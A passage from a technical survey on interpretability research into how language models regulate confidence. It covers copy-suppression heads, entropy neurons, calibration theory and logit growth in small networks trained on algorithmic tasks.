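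This figure reflects what the head writes, but not when it acts or how strongly, because the ablation keeps the head's real attention weights and the real strength with which it suppresses each token. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the unembedding directions of the tokens in the context. That version explained just 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments such as grouping related words.

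The figure also depends on the measure. The partial ablation preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute change in loss on individual tokens. One reason for the gap is that the divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the head lowers a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in two thousand, the overall distribution hardly changes, but the loss rises by 0.69 nats when that token comes next.

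A baseline of zero would also be too generous, because many other heads in the last three layers kept more than half of their effect under this kind of ablation, though none scored as high as head 10.7. The agreement between the weights, the text samples and the ablation is therefore stronger evidence for the copy-suppression account than the percentage alone.

The head helps the model slightly. Ablating its direct path to the logits raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, from 3.03, and ablating its effects through later components raised it by 0.0016. According to the blog post *All's Fair in Love and Love*, which is about the paper, head 11.10 also suppresses copies, to a lesser extent.

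### Anti-induction

Copy suppression also gives a simpler explanation for the anti-copying heads that Olsson and colleagues noticed. When a text contains "The cat sat" and later repeats "The cat", such a head makes "sat" less likely to come next, a behaviour McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction. They argue that the head doesn't need to search for the first "The cat", because induction heads have already predicted "sat" and the head finds the earlier "sat" by matching it to this prediction.

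The link between heads' scores on repeated random tokens and on the name task supports this explanation, but the link covers only heads that lower the right answer in both tasks. When the researchers compared anti-induction with copy suppression on ordinary text, they found some heads that do only one of the two. A more direct test would be to ablate the induction heads and check whether anti-induction disappears.

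### Copy suppression in other models

The evidence is strongest for other GPT-2 models. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head in GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three that most suppressed the right answer in the name task. The researchers also found weaker cases in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout or a shared embedding matrix, so copy suppression doesn't depend on either.

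The published version of the paper extends the search to a Pythia model with over 6 billion parameters and to Llama 2 7B and 13B. Head 26.28 in the 7B model and head 30.24 in the 13B model suppress copies on ordinary text, but their direct effects are much smaller than those of the GPT-2 heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour among them. On the name task, the Llama heads no longer divide into those that make the right name more likely and those that make it less likely. The researchers say they have no mechanistic account of copy suppression in these larger models.

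The same behaviour can help on the name task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the task's circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier layers predict both names, and the copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the more repeated one, which is the wrong answer. This may not conflict with the earlier results on Pythia, because McDougall and colleagues scored heads only by their effect on the right name. A head that lowers both names' logits, but the wrong name's more, would count as negative on their score even though it increases the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

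*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found a related effect in a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, though it didn't test copy suppression itself. When a negation is added to the prompt, head 31.13 makes the model's original answer less likely, partly through its attention to that answer's tokens. Restoring this part of the head's output to its value without the negation raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats. The head's effect resembles copy suppression, but the negation triggers it, and an earlier prediction of the answer may not be enough to trigger it on its own.

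Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that whole layers can also correct each other. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The researchers distinguish this from copy suppression, and their results support the distinction because they found no such reversal in GPT-2, where copy suppression is strongest.

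### Effect on calibration

Like head 10.7, heads 11.10 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small noticeably raise the entropy. McDougall and colleagues also measured each head's direct effect on overconfidence, using a score that compares the model's calibration curve with that of a model that is always certain. The score is 0 for a calibrated model, 1 for a completely overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Head 10.7 lowered this score the most, while most other heads raised it.

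The paper also states that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts the other results. If the head lowers overconfidence, removing that effect should make the model more overconfident, as the entropy result also suggests. The paper's statement probably has the direction reversed, so it shouldn't count as further evidence.

Even if the head's effect is large compared with the model's original overconfidence, it may be small in absolute terms. Models are usually close to calibrated after pretraining, so a slight change can double the remaining error or reverse its sign. The paper's scores are for one model and one dataset. Repeating the experiment and reporting the calibration error with and without the head would establish the size and direction of the effect.

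### Why such a head might form

McDougall and colleagues propose three reasons, which they call speculative, why training might produce these heads. They also point out that a head may form for one reason and end up being useful for another.

One proposal is that the heads curb overconfidence. Raising a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats if that token comes next, but raises it by 2.3 nats if another token does, assuming the probabilities of all other tokens fall by the same factor. The entropy and calibration results fit this proposal, but they would look much the same if the head formed to correct bad copies. The high-impact samples don't help decide between the two explanations, because the copied token only had to be among the ten most likely predictions. The researchers suggest checking whether the model was nearly certain of the wrong token in such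 cases, especially while the head was forming.

This proposal also needs an explanation of why the copying heads don't just copy less. A later head may have an advantage because it receives the combined prediction of the components before it. If several components each raise the logit for "love" by a reasonable amount, the total may still be too high, and a later head can correct it.

A suppressing head can also increase a model's confidence. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a toy model, a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, one head learned to copy the next number, while the other attended to the same numbers and lowered their logits. Mean-ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss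 and the entropy. The head therefore made the model more confident, which was useful because each list has only one correct order.

Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that suppressing heads adjust copying in whichever direction lowers the loss. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose because the two heads in their model are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't respond to what the other has predicted. They also suggest that the suppressing head formed because the task was too easy to need two full copying heads, and weight decay had shrunk the weaker one. This could explain a suppressing head in a small network, but it does little to explain one in GPT-2.

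Another proposal is that the heads correct naive copying. Once a text mentions Adobe, "Adobe" becomes more likely to appear again, so early layers may learn to raise the probability of such words at every later position. A later head could then suppress the copies that don't fit. The examples from OpenWebText match this proposal closely. The exceptions among function words also match it, because seeing "of" once hardly makes another "of" more likely, which would leave little copying to correct. But function words also have short unembedding vectors, which could explain the exceptions under the other two proposals.

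If this proposal is right, copying should develop before suppression. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found this order in Pythia models on the name task, but did not settle what causes it.

The last proposal is that suppression heads form to cancel self-prediction, the tendency of a model with a shared embedding matrix to predict the current token again. Self-prediction might make the heads stronger or help them form in GPT-2, but it can't be the general explanation. It arises if a token's embedding stays in the residual stream and the same matrix converts the stream to logits, so that after "love" the model would predict another "love". The strongest suppression heads are in GPT-2 models, which all share the matrix, but Pythia models have suppression heads without sharing it. The main examples also involve a different kind of copying. In "All's fair in love and",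 the head suppresses "love", while the current token is "and".

The explanation that the head corrects naive copying is the best supported of the three, because it explains which tokens the head suppresses and also applies to models with separate embeddings. But it mainly describes what the trained head does. To show why the head forms, researchers would need to vary how much a model copies during training and see whether suppression also changes.

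### Correcting content or regulating confidence

In the proverb example, lowering the logit for "love" by 2 raises the entropy from 0.71 to 0.83 nats and reduces the loss on "war" to 0.41 nats. Halving all the logits raises the entropy further, to 0.95 nats, but "love" remains the top prediction and the loss on "war" falls only to 1.10 nats. Most of the benefit of lowering "love" therefore comes from choosing the right token, not from making the prediction less confident overall.

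The targeted cut is also riskier. If "love" does come next, the cut adds 1.06 nats to the loss, while halving the logits adds only 0.26. Head 10.7 does harm almost as often as it helps, so it does not reliably detect bad copies. It responds to a token that is predicted and present in the context, whether or not the token is right. Results on the name task also fit this pattern, since such heads suppress the right name in GPT-2 small and the wrong one in Pythia.

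Copy suppression is therefore better described as a correction to particular predictions that also improves calibration. Correcting a prediction also corrects overconfidence when the model is overconfident specifically about copied tokens. For example, if earlier layers give copied tokens a probability of 60% but these tokens come next only 40% of the time, lowering their logits corrects both the content and the confidence of the prediction.

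Researchers could test whether a copy-suppression head regulates confidence by grouping copied predictions by their probability at the head's input and checking how often each group is right. If it does, it should suppress most where the gap between probability and accuracy is largest. They could also replace the head's output with a uniform shrinking of the logits that produces the same entropy at each token. If the loss stayed as low as before, the head's benefit would come from reduced confidence. If the loss rose, which token the head suppresses would also matter.

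## Hedging on repeated text and contradicted facts

Entropy neurons also respond when a model copies from earlier text. A copy-suppression head such as 10.7 lowers the logit of the copied token, whereas an entropy neuron should shrink all the logits and leave the top prediction unchanged. Researchers have examined this on repeated text, where copying usually gives the right token, and in prompts that contradict a known fact, where copying gives a different answer from the model's memory.

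### Repeated passages

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100-token passages of web text, each followed by a copy of itself. The model could predict most of the second copy from the first, so its loss and entropy fell there. Four of the six entropy neurons they had selected changed activation substantially, and entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons that changed most.

The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation on the second copy to its average on the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, but clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised it, so the six neurons don't all affect entropy in the same direction.

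The 70% figure is relative to an entropy that was already low. If the copied token has a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative has the rest, the entropy is 0.20 nats. Raising the copied token's probability to 0.99 cuts the entropy by 72%, to 0.06 nats, although the model is nearly certain in both cases.

The same numbers show when hedging pays. Lowering the copied token's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 costs 0.04 nats if the repeat continues and saves 1.61 nats if it breaks off. If $r$ is the chance that it breaks off at the next token, hedging lowers the average loss when

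$$r \ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} > (1-r)\ln\frac{0.99}{0.95}$$

which works out to $r$ above 2.5%. A repeat with that chance of ending at each token lasts about 40 tokens on average. Hedging therefore pays for names and stock phrases, which usually end much sooner, but not for a long document pasted twice.

The duplicated passages always repeat in full, so hedging on them can only raise the loss. The experiment shows that the neuron responds to repetition, but not that the response is useful. Stolfo and colleagues also tested 1,000 web texts in which a six-token phrase occurs twice, and clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%. This sample still excludes repeats that stopped after two or three tokens, where hedging should help most. Ordinary text provides better evidence that the neuron is useful, because there it lowers the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

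Neuron 11.2870 fires strongly on the first few tokens of a long repeat, raising the entropy, and then its activation falls. This timing fits hedging well, because a repeat is much more likely to continue after twenty matching tokens than after only a few. For example, if a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith" and reaches "Mr." again, another name could easily follow.

Some token-frequency neurons have the opposite effect on repeated text. In Pythia 410M, neuron 23.417 and two others make the model more confident on the second copy.

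### From induction heads to entropy neurons

An entropy neuron's input comes only from the residual stream at its own position, so earlier components must detect the repeat. Stolfo and colleagues tested heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small. They switched a head off by making it attend only to the first token, where such heads mostly attend when there is nothing to copy. Switching off head 5.1 reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 on the second copy from about 9 to 4. Switching off either of the other two alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. Switching off other heads in the same layers had little effect.

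The neuron seems to respond more to copying itself than to the particular token being copied. To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output with its average over the second copy, which keeps any general sign that copying is under way but removes the information about which token to copy. When they did this to head 5.1, the neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to 8.

This signal isn't enough by itself, because adding the same average output on the first copy hardly changed the neurons' activations. The induction heads also had little direct effect on five of the six neurons, and that effect often lowered the activation. The MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and head 11.8 contributed more directly. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that such later components combine the induction heads' signal with evidence from duplicate-token heads, but they did not trace the full path.

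In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link in newer models that answer questions from a supplied text. On correct answers where the five strongest induction heads had been active, they ablated those heads. This typically made the entropy neurons less active in the three models tested, while ablating five random heads made almost no difference. Ablating the entropy neurons lowered the entropy, but ablating random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it.

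Removing the induction heads still raised the entropy overall, so the heads make the model more confident on balance and the entropy neurons offset only part of this effect. The study also chose its neurons only by their low LogitVar and didn't test whether they act through the final normalization, so some may not be entropy neurons in the strict sense.

Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this hedging makes entropy a poor sign that an answer is unsupported, because a correct answer copied from a document can still have high entropy. To correct for this, they multiply the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were. For Llama 2 7B on a set of web-search questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers from 0.65 to 0.72. For Llama 3.1 8B on conversational questions, the AUROC was 0.81 both with the correction and with average entropy alone. The gains are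 weak evidence about entropy neurons, since the inactivity measure alone predicts unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73. Combining it with entropy could help even in a model without entropy neurons.

### Prompts that contradict a known fact

A typical prompt in the other situation is "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) built about 10,000 such prompts for each model they studied. They first had the model complete each statement on its own and treated its answer as its stored knowledge, whether or not it was true. For the false statements, they used answers of the right type to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

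The model then completed the full prompt with up to ten tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. The researchers classified each answer as matching the context, the remembered answer or neither. An answer that matches neither can still be right. Llama 3 8B's remembered answer for the capital city of Harney County was "Oregon", but when the prompt gave "Taiwan", the model answered "Burns", the county seat.

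Models usually follow the context when it contradicts a fact they learned in training, so few answers are left that could switch to the context's version. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single contradicting source 94% to 100% of the time.

*Context Copying Modulation* used these prompts to test entropy neurons in five models. It mean-ablated the selected neurons and compared the effect with that of ablating 100 random sets of the same size from the last layer. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory switched to the context's answer, against 0.3% under random ablation. Only 0.4% of the remembered answers switched, against 0.2% under random ablation.

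| Model | Answers that changed category | Percentile among random sets | Neither to context (random) | Remembered to context (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

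Ablation changed the category of at most 1% of all answers. The larger figures, from 2% to 6%, are shares of smaller groups: the remembered answers in Mistral 7B and, in the other models, the answers that had matched neither source. The total effect was near the top 1% of random sets in three models, but in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B nearly one random set in ten had a larger effect. The pattern was also reversed in Mistral 7B, where remembered answers switched to the context and other answers didn't.

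Fewer than 2 in every thousand last-layer neurons produce these effects. In Phi-1.5, the share is 12 of 8,192 neurons, or about 0.15%, which the paper misstates at one point as 1.5%.

*Context Copying Modulation* concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. It bases this on how many answers switched to the context's answer, but others switched away from it. The published rates imply that about a sixth of Phi-1.5's answers had matched neither source, so the 2.5% of these that switched to the context's answer are about 0.4% of all prompts. Up to 0.4% of prompts switched away from the context's answer. In Llama 3 8B, fewer than 2% of answers had matched neither source, and the rates imply that more answers switched away from the context's answer than to it.

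The case for inhibition is stronger in GPT-2 small, where ablating the neurons moved almost no answers away from the context. But the neurons did little to protect remembered answers, since ablation switched 0.0% of them to the context's answer. By contrast, ablating copy-suppression heads 10.7 and 11.10 removed most of the true answers in a similar experiment by Ortu and colleagues.

The random sets are also a weak control because they match the selected neurons only in number. The activations of entropy neurons change unusually strongly on repeated text, and these prompts repeat most of a sentence. Mean ablation may therefore disturb the selected neurons more than the random ones. Sets matched for the size of the vector they write would be a fairer control.

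### What a changed answer implies

Although the changes are few, they show that the selected neurons do more than regulate confidence. The models in this experiment always chose the token with the highest logit. A neuron that only rescaled the logits would have kept their order, so it could not have changed the first token of any answer.

It could not have changed a later token either, because a last-layer neuron affects later steps only through the tokens the model writes. If the first token stays the same, so does the second, and so on through the answer. This would not hold with random sampling, because rescaling changes how often the model picks each token.

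Something must therefore have reordered the logits whenever an answer changed. One possible cause is the small part of a neuron's output that lies outside the null space and affects the logits directly. It could change the answer when the top two logits are close. Tighidet and colleagues found that remembered answers tend to concern subjects that appear more often in a large training text, so the model may prefer these answers by a wider margin, which would make them harder to change.

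In a more extreme test, *Context Copying Modulation* set the selected neurons in Llama 3 8B far above their usual activations, which changed the category of 99.5% of answers. These changes required a direct effect, because rescaling alone could not have changed any category. When the neurons write a large enough vector, it dominates the residual stream, and after normalization even the small part of it that affects the logits determines the prediction. Such activations are far from normal, so the result does not show how strong the direct effect usually is.

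Another possible cause is the vector $\beta$, which GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds after the division. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that it favours common words. An entropy neuron shrinks the rest of each logit but not $\beta$'s contribution, so the scaling isn't perfectly uniform. Suppose "Italy" has a logit of 2.0, none of it from $\beta$, while "the" has 1.8, of which 0.8 comes from $\beta$. If a neuron halves everything except $\beta$'s contribution, "Italy" falls to 1.0 and "the" to 1.3, so "the" now ranks higher. Ablating the neuron would restore the copied answer, "Italy", which would fit the switches toward the context in GPT-2 small.

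Llama 3 8B uses RMSNorm and has no $\beta$, so normalization can't change the order of its logits, and every changed answer must start with a direct effect. In GPT-2 small, either cause is possible. The published results don't record which token changed first or how close the two candidates were.

Repeating the ablation in GPT-2 small with the denominator of the final normalization held fixed would help separate direct effects from rescaling around $\beta$. Answers that still changed would point to direct effects, while answers that changed only when the denominator could vary would show that rescaling had contributed.

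## Why training on certain labels gives no reason to hedge

Hedging lowers a language model's loss on text where the model is confidently wrong. In a task such as modular addition, each input has exactly one correct answer, and a network can learn to give it every time. Networks trained on such deterministic labels should have no use for a component that hedges. The argument has three premises:

1. Training keeps a component only if it lowers the training loss by more than its weights cost in weight decay.
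2. A component that lowers confidence reduces the loss only where the network is overconfident.
3. A network that gives the right answer to every training example is never overconfident on those examples.

If all three premises hold, training won't produce a hedging component in such a network, and weight decay will shrink one that forms by chance. The premise about weight decay is only a rule of thumb, because an optimizer adjusts individual weights and doesn't calculate whether a whole component reduces the loss by more than it adds to the weight penalty.

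### How the loss depends on the scale of the logits

A short derivation supports the premise about overconfidence. Suppose a component multiplies all the logits by a common factor $a$, and let $y$ be the right token. The loss and its rate of change are

$$L(a) = -a z_y + \log \sum_j e^{a z_j}, \qquad \frac{dL}{da} = \sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ at scale $a$. The last sum is the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities. An average can't exceed the largest value, so if the right token has the largest logit, the derivative is negative at every $a$. (The only exception is a tie between all the tokens.) A larger scale then always lowers the loss, however confident the model already is.

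In the rice example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probability-weighted average logit is 3.65. If "saffron" comes next, the derivative is −0.35, so raising the scale by 1% lowers the loss by 0.0035 nats. If "salt" comes next, the derivative is 1.65, and the same change raises the loss by 0.016 nats.

With only two possible answers, the best scale has a simple formula. Suppose the leading answer is ahead by a margin of $m$ and is right a fraction $q$ of the time. At scale $a$, the model gives it a probability of $1/(1+e^{-am})$, and the average loss is lowest when this probability equals $q$:

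$$a^* = \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best scale is $1.39/m$ at an accuracy of 80%, $4.60/m$ at 99% and $6.91/m$ at 99.9%. If $m$ is 2, a model that is right 80% of the time should multiply its logits by 0.69, which lowers its confidence from 88% to 80%. At 100%, there is no best scale, because the loss, $\ln(1+e^{-am})$, keeps falling as $a$ grows and never reaches zero.

The formula depends on the model's accuracy, not on whether the label is certain. A large number is either prime or not, but a small network might only be able to guess which from cues such as the last digit. If it were right 80% of the time on numbers it hadn't memorized, hedging would help it as much as it helps an equally accurate model whose labels are random. Deterministic labels therefore remove the reason to hedge only once the network can fit them.

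### When a separate regulator pays

Even when labels are uncertain, a model may not need a separate regulator. If it is overconfident by the same factor in every context, training can shrink the unembedding matrix by that factor. This changes the logits just as a regulator would, and it reduces the weight penalty, whereas a regulator would add to it. A separate component is useful only if the right correction varies between inputs, earlier components overshoot, and one shared correction is more efficient than fixing each of them.

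A correction that varies with context can reduce loss substantially. Suppose a model's top answer is right 99% of the time in half of all contexts and 60% of the time in the other half, but the model produces the same margin in both. With two possible answers, the best single scale gives a confidence of 79.5% everywhere and an average loss of 0.51 nats. A component that distinguished the two kinds of context and set the best scale for each would reduce the loss to 0.36 nats.

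But the model could also produce different margins from the start, so a later correction is useful only if the earlier components get the margins wrong. They may do so by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a word starts at even odds, and two components each multiply its odds by 4 because it appeared in the previous sentence. Their contributions to the logits add up, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the word gets a probability of 94% instead of the correct 80%. The best candidate for such overshooting in real models is the naive copying that McDougall and colleagues proposed. In Pythia, Dahiya and Blondin found that writing the repeated name was already harmful before suppression developed.

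Whether a shared correction is simpler than separate ones is harder to check, because that requires comparing the trained model with alternatives that training never produced. An entropy neuron does look simple in one respect, since its single fixed direction works in every context. If twenty earlier components contribute to overconfidence, changing how one neuron responds may be easier than making each of the twenty depend on the others.

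None of this applies to a network that already ranks the right answer first on every training example. Its earlier components can't favour that answer too strongly, because the label is certain.

### Why minimizing the loss leads to calibration

A more general theory explains why whole models tend to be calibrated, whichever components are responsible. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a model making yes-or-no predictions is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output probabilities would lower its average loss.

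Suppose an event happens on only 60% of the occasions when the model gives it a probability of 70%. Replacing 70% with 60% on those occasions lowers the average loss there by 0.023 nats, so the original predictions were not optimal. If the event instead happens on 70% of those occasions, replacing 70% with any other number raises the loss. The model can still be far from the best possible predictor, because the equivalence concerns only changes that depend on its current output. The paper calls this condition local optimality.

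Real models are only nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with error bounds. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in cross-entropy loss that a smooth adjustment of the logit could achieve, and let $E$ be a smoothed measure of calibration error. Then

$$2E^2 \le G \le 4E$$

If the best adjustment would lower the loss by only 0.0002 nats, $E$ is at most 0.01. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues got only small gains from correcting the outputs of 45 public models, as one would expect if the models were close to this condition.

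The theorem doesn't show that training reaches local optimality. Błasiok and colleagues offer a plausible reason to expect that it does. A few extra layers could compute a simple correction, so a well-trained deep network has probably learned any correction that would noticeably help. They prove a related result for an idealized kind of training that minimizes squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of complexity. If a correction adds at most one unit, it can't reduce the finished model's squared error by more than $\lambda$, since making it would then have lowered the total. This is a more exact form of the premise that a component must be worth its weight penalty.

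A model that can't represent the correction may stay miscalibrated. The paper's example is logistic regression on a single number $x$, which is spread evenly from −3 to 1 for one class and from −1 to 3 for the other. Between −1 and 1, the two classes are equally likely, and outside that range the class is certain. Logistic regression can't fit this pattern because its logit must be linear in $x$. Its best fit is badly calibrated, even though predicting 50% for every $x$ would be perfectly calibrated.

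*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the theory from single predictions to the meaning of whole answers. Suppose a model gives an answer a total probability of 70% across all its phrasings, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing would reduce the loss. The paper proves that a model is calibrated about meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. It then assumes that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, and argues that these are easy only if the model can estimate how likely each answer is before writing the first word.

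The theory predicts that a base model will be well calibrated when it answers directly but may be poorly calibrated when it reasons step by step, because it can't predict beforehand where the reasoning will lead. More than 650 evaluations on four question sets matched this prediction. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but on mathematics problems they became underconfident when they reasoned first. In a further test on school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 models were better calibrated where small add-on modules could predict the distribution of the models' own answers from the question alone. The theory doesn't predict good calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimize this loss.

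Good calibration still isn't evidence that a model contains entropy neurons, because the theorem also applies if the earlier components produce the right margins themselves. When labels are certain and a network gets all of them right, the theorem leads to the same conclusion as the scale derivation. Predictions made with 90% confidence are then right 100% of the time, so raising the confidence lowers the loss, and only complete certainty is calibrated.

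### Logits that keep growing

Experiments on algorithmic tasks show this pressure toward certainty. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113, without weight decay in most runs. Once a network fitted all its training examples, the updates mostly scaled up its existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights rose as high as 0.9. Such updates scale up all the logits by the same factor without changing the answers. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization.

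The push toward greater confidence ends when the computer runs out of numerical precision. Once the right answer is far enough ahead, the other terms in the softmax's denominator are too small to change the rounded sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their experiments, improvement on unseen examples stopped when collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones.

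In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) measured the point at which collapse begins, using the natural log of the odds of the right answer. It begins at log-odds of about 5.5 in a common 16-bit format, 16.6 in 32 bits and 36.7 in 64 bits. At 16.6, all the wrong answers together have a probability of about 6 in 100 million. Nanda and colleagues' average loss on unseen pairs would correspond to log-odds of about 15 if all pairs were equally easy.

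*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* also gives a more accurate way to compute the loss, which removes the collapse and shows where the logits would otherwise stop. Networks trained on addition modulo 31 kept growing more confident without weight decay, but with it their log-odds levelled off near $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant in the AdamW optimizer.

AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus $\varepsilon$, so it takes steps of about the same size even as the gradients shrink. Once the gradients fall below $\varepsilon$, the steps shrink too, and weight decay can balance them. For three values of $\varepsilon$, the formula predicts log-odds of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and Barron and colleagues measured 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. Accuracy on unseen pairs was at least 98.9% in all three cases. The networks' final confidence therefore depended on an optimizer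 setting and almost not at all on how often they were right.

Two results from Prieto and colleagues help identify the cause. Squared-error loss sets a target value for each logit, so it penalizes logits that are too large and doesn't produce the same unlimited growth. They also built an optimizer that removes the part of each update that only scales the existing weights. Networks trained with it learned to handle unseen examples without the usual long delay, so the growing confidence was not helping networks learn the task.

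Higher precision only postpones the problem, as *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) points out. The paper also reports that rescaling the logits inside the loss so that they never differ by more than 20 did not stop the growth during training. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. This fits the derivation, because a language model's top prediction is often wrong on natural text, and those mistakes limit how large a scale is useful.

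### Uncertainty that remains in small networks

A half-trained network may be wrong about examples it hasn't seen, but those errors can't cause a hedging component to form, because only training examples contribute to the updates. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but took about 10,000 passes through the data to do well on the rest. In between, its loss on the unseen pairs was high, and hedging would have lowered it, but that loss had no effect on the updates.

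Błasiok and colleagues also distinguish between the loss on new data, which calibration depends on, and the loss on the training data, which training minimizes. The two losses are nearly equal for a language model that sees most of its text once, but not for a small network that sees the same few thousand pairs thousands of times.

The objection is stronger before the network has fitted its training pairs, because hedging can then lower the training loss. A hedging component might form during this phase and stop being useful later, so researchers who examine only finished networks could miss it. Hedging can also lower the training loss in a network that gets fresh examples at every step and still makes mistakes.

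Weight decay limits how confident a network becomes, but it doesn't create a need for hedging either. The network can reduce the weight penalty by shrinking the weights that produce its logits. Adding a neuron to lower the logits would increase both the weight penalty and the loss.

Weight decay could, however, favour a component that raises confidence without adding much to the size of the weights. The suppressing head in the sorting network of Urdshals and Urdshals, where every answer was certain, may be one. For lists with a similar average gap between neighbouring numbers, the weaker head was almost inactive when the gaps varied little, suppressed copies when they varied more, and handled part of the range of numbers when they varied most. In a version with three heads, one head became a suppressor even on ordinary lists.

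The suppressing head shows that networks trained on certain labels can have components that regulate confidence. The derivation supports only the claim that these networks should lack components that *lower* confidence in the right answer.

A head can also suppress tokens without regulating confidence. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads in a Sudoku-solving network that lower a digit's logit throughout a column that already contains it. Ruling out illegal digits is part of solving the puzzle, so finding a suppressing head in a small network doesn't show that the network hedges.

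Some small networks have to predict things that are uncertain. Nanda and colleagues avoided this by reading the output only after the equals sign. Otherwise, their network would also have had to predict the second number from the first, with all 113 numbers about equally likely. Urdshals and Urdshals likewise left the unsorted numbers out of the loss.

Othello-GPT, by contrast, predicts moves that are more uncertain in some positions than in others. The version in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) is an eight-layer transformer that predicts the next move in random games of Othello. If each legal move is equally likely, the lowest possible loss is 1.39 nats with four legal moves and 2.30 nats with ten.

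Even this task may not require a hedging component. Suppose the network gives every legal move the same high logit and every illegal move the same low one. The softmax then divides the probability among the legal moves, so the entropy adjusts automatically to their number. The next move always has the highest logit, tied with the other legal moves, so scaling up the logits still lowers the loss. Hedging can lower the loss only where the logits are wrong, for example because the network has misidentified the legal moves.

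### A prediction without a search

Nobody appears to have searched trained algorithmic networks for entropy neurons or token-frequency neurons. Stolfo and colleagues examined only language models. The absence of these neurons from small networks whose labels are certain is therefore still a prediction.

The usual modular-addition network would also be a poor place to test this, because it lacks LayerNorm. Entropy neurons can't work without LayerNorm, whatever the labels are, as Baroni and colleagues showed in GPT-2. The network does have a null space, since its unembedding matrix maps 128 dimensions to 113 logits, leaving at least 15 dimensions that don't affect the logits. Adding a final normalization would make entropy neurons possible.

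Token-frequency neurons and copy-suppression heads would be even less useful on this task. Each of the 113 answers occurs equally often over all the pairs, so the log frequencies are all the same and a token-frequency neuron would have nothing to shift. The answer repeats one of the two input numbers only when the other is zero, so the network is unlikely to learn the naive copying that a copy-suppression head could correct.

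With a final normalization, the argument also implies that once the network has fitted its training examples, updates should push the part of the residual stream in the null space toward zero, since that part shrinks the logits. Researchers could measure this part's length during training, then mean-ablate the last-layer neurons, once with the normalization's denominator free to change and once with it held fixed. A neuron that still consistently lowered confidence through the normalization long after the network had fitted every example would be evidence against the argument. Finding no such neuron would support the argument only if the same search found one in a network with the same architecture trained on uncertain labels.

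## Synthetic tasks with built-in randomness

In some synthetic tasks, a program generates sequences from a random process with known rules, so researchers can calculate the ideal probability of every next token and compare it with the model's. They can't do this with natural text, where the true probabilities are unknown. Modular addition has only one correct answer to each problem, so a trained network has no uncertainty to represent. Tasks with built-in randomness can require even a small network to spread its probability over several tokens. So far, though, researchers have mostly used these tasks to study how networks find the answer, rather than how they regulate confidence.

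### Markov chains learned in context

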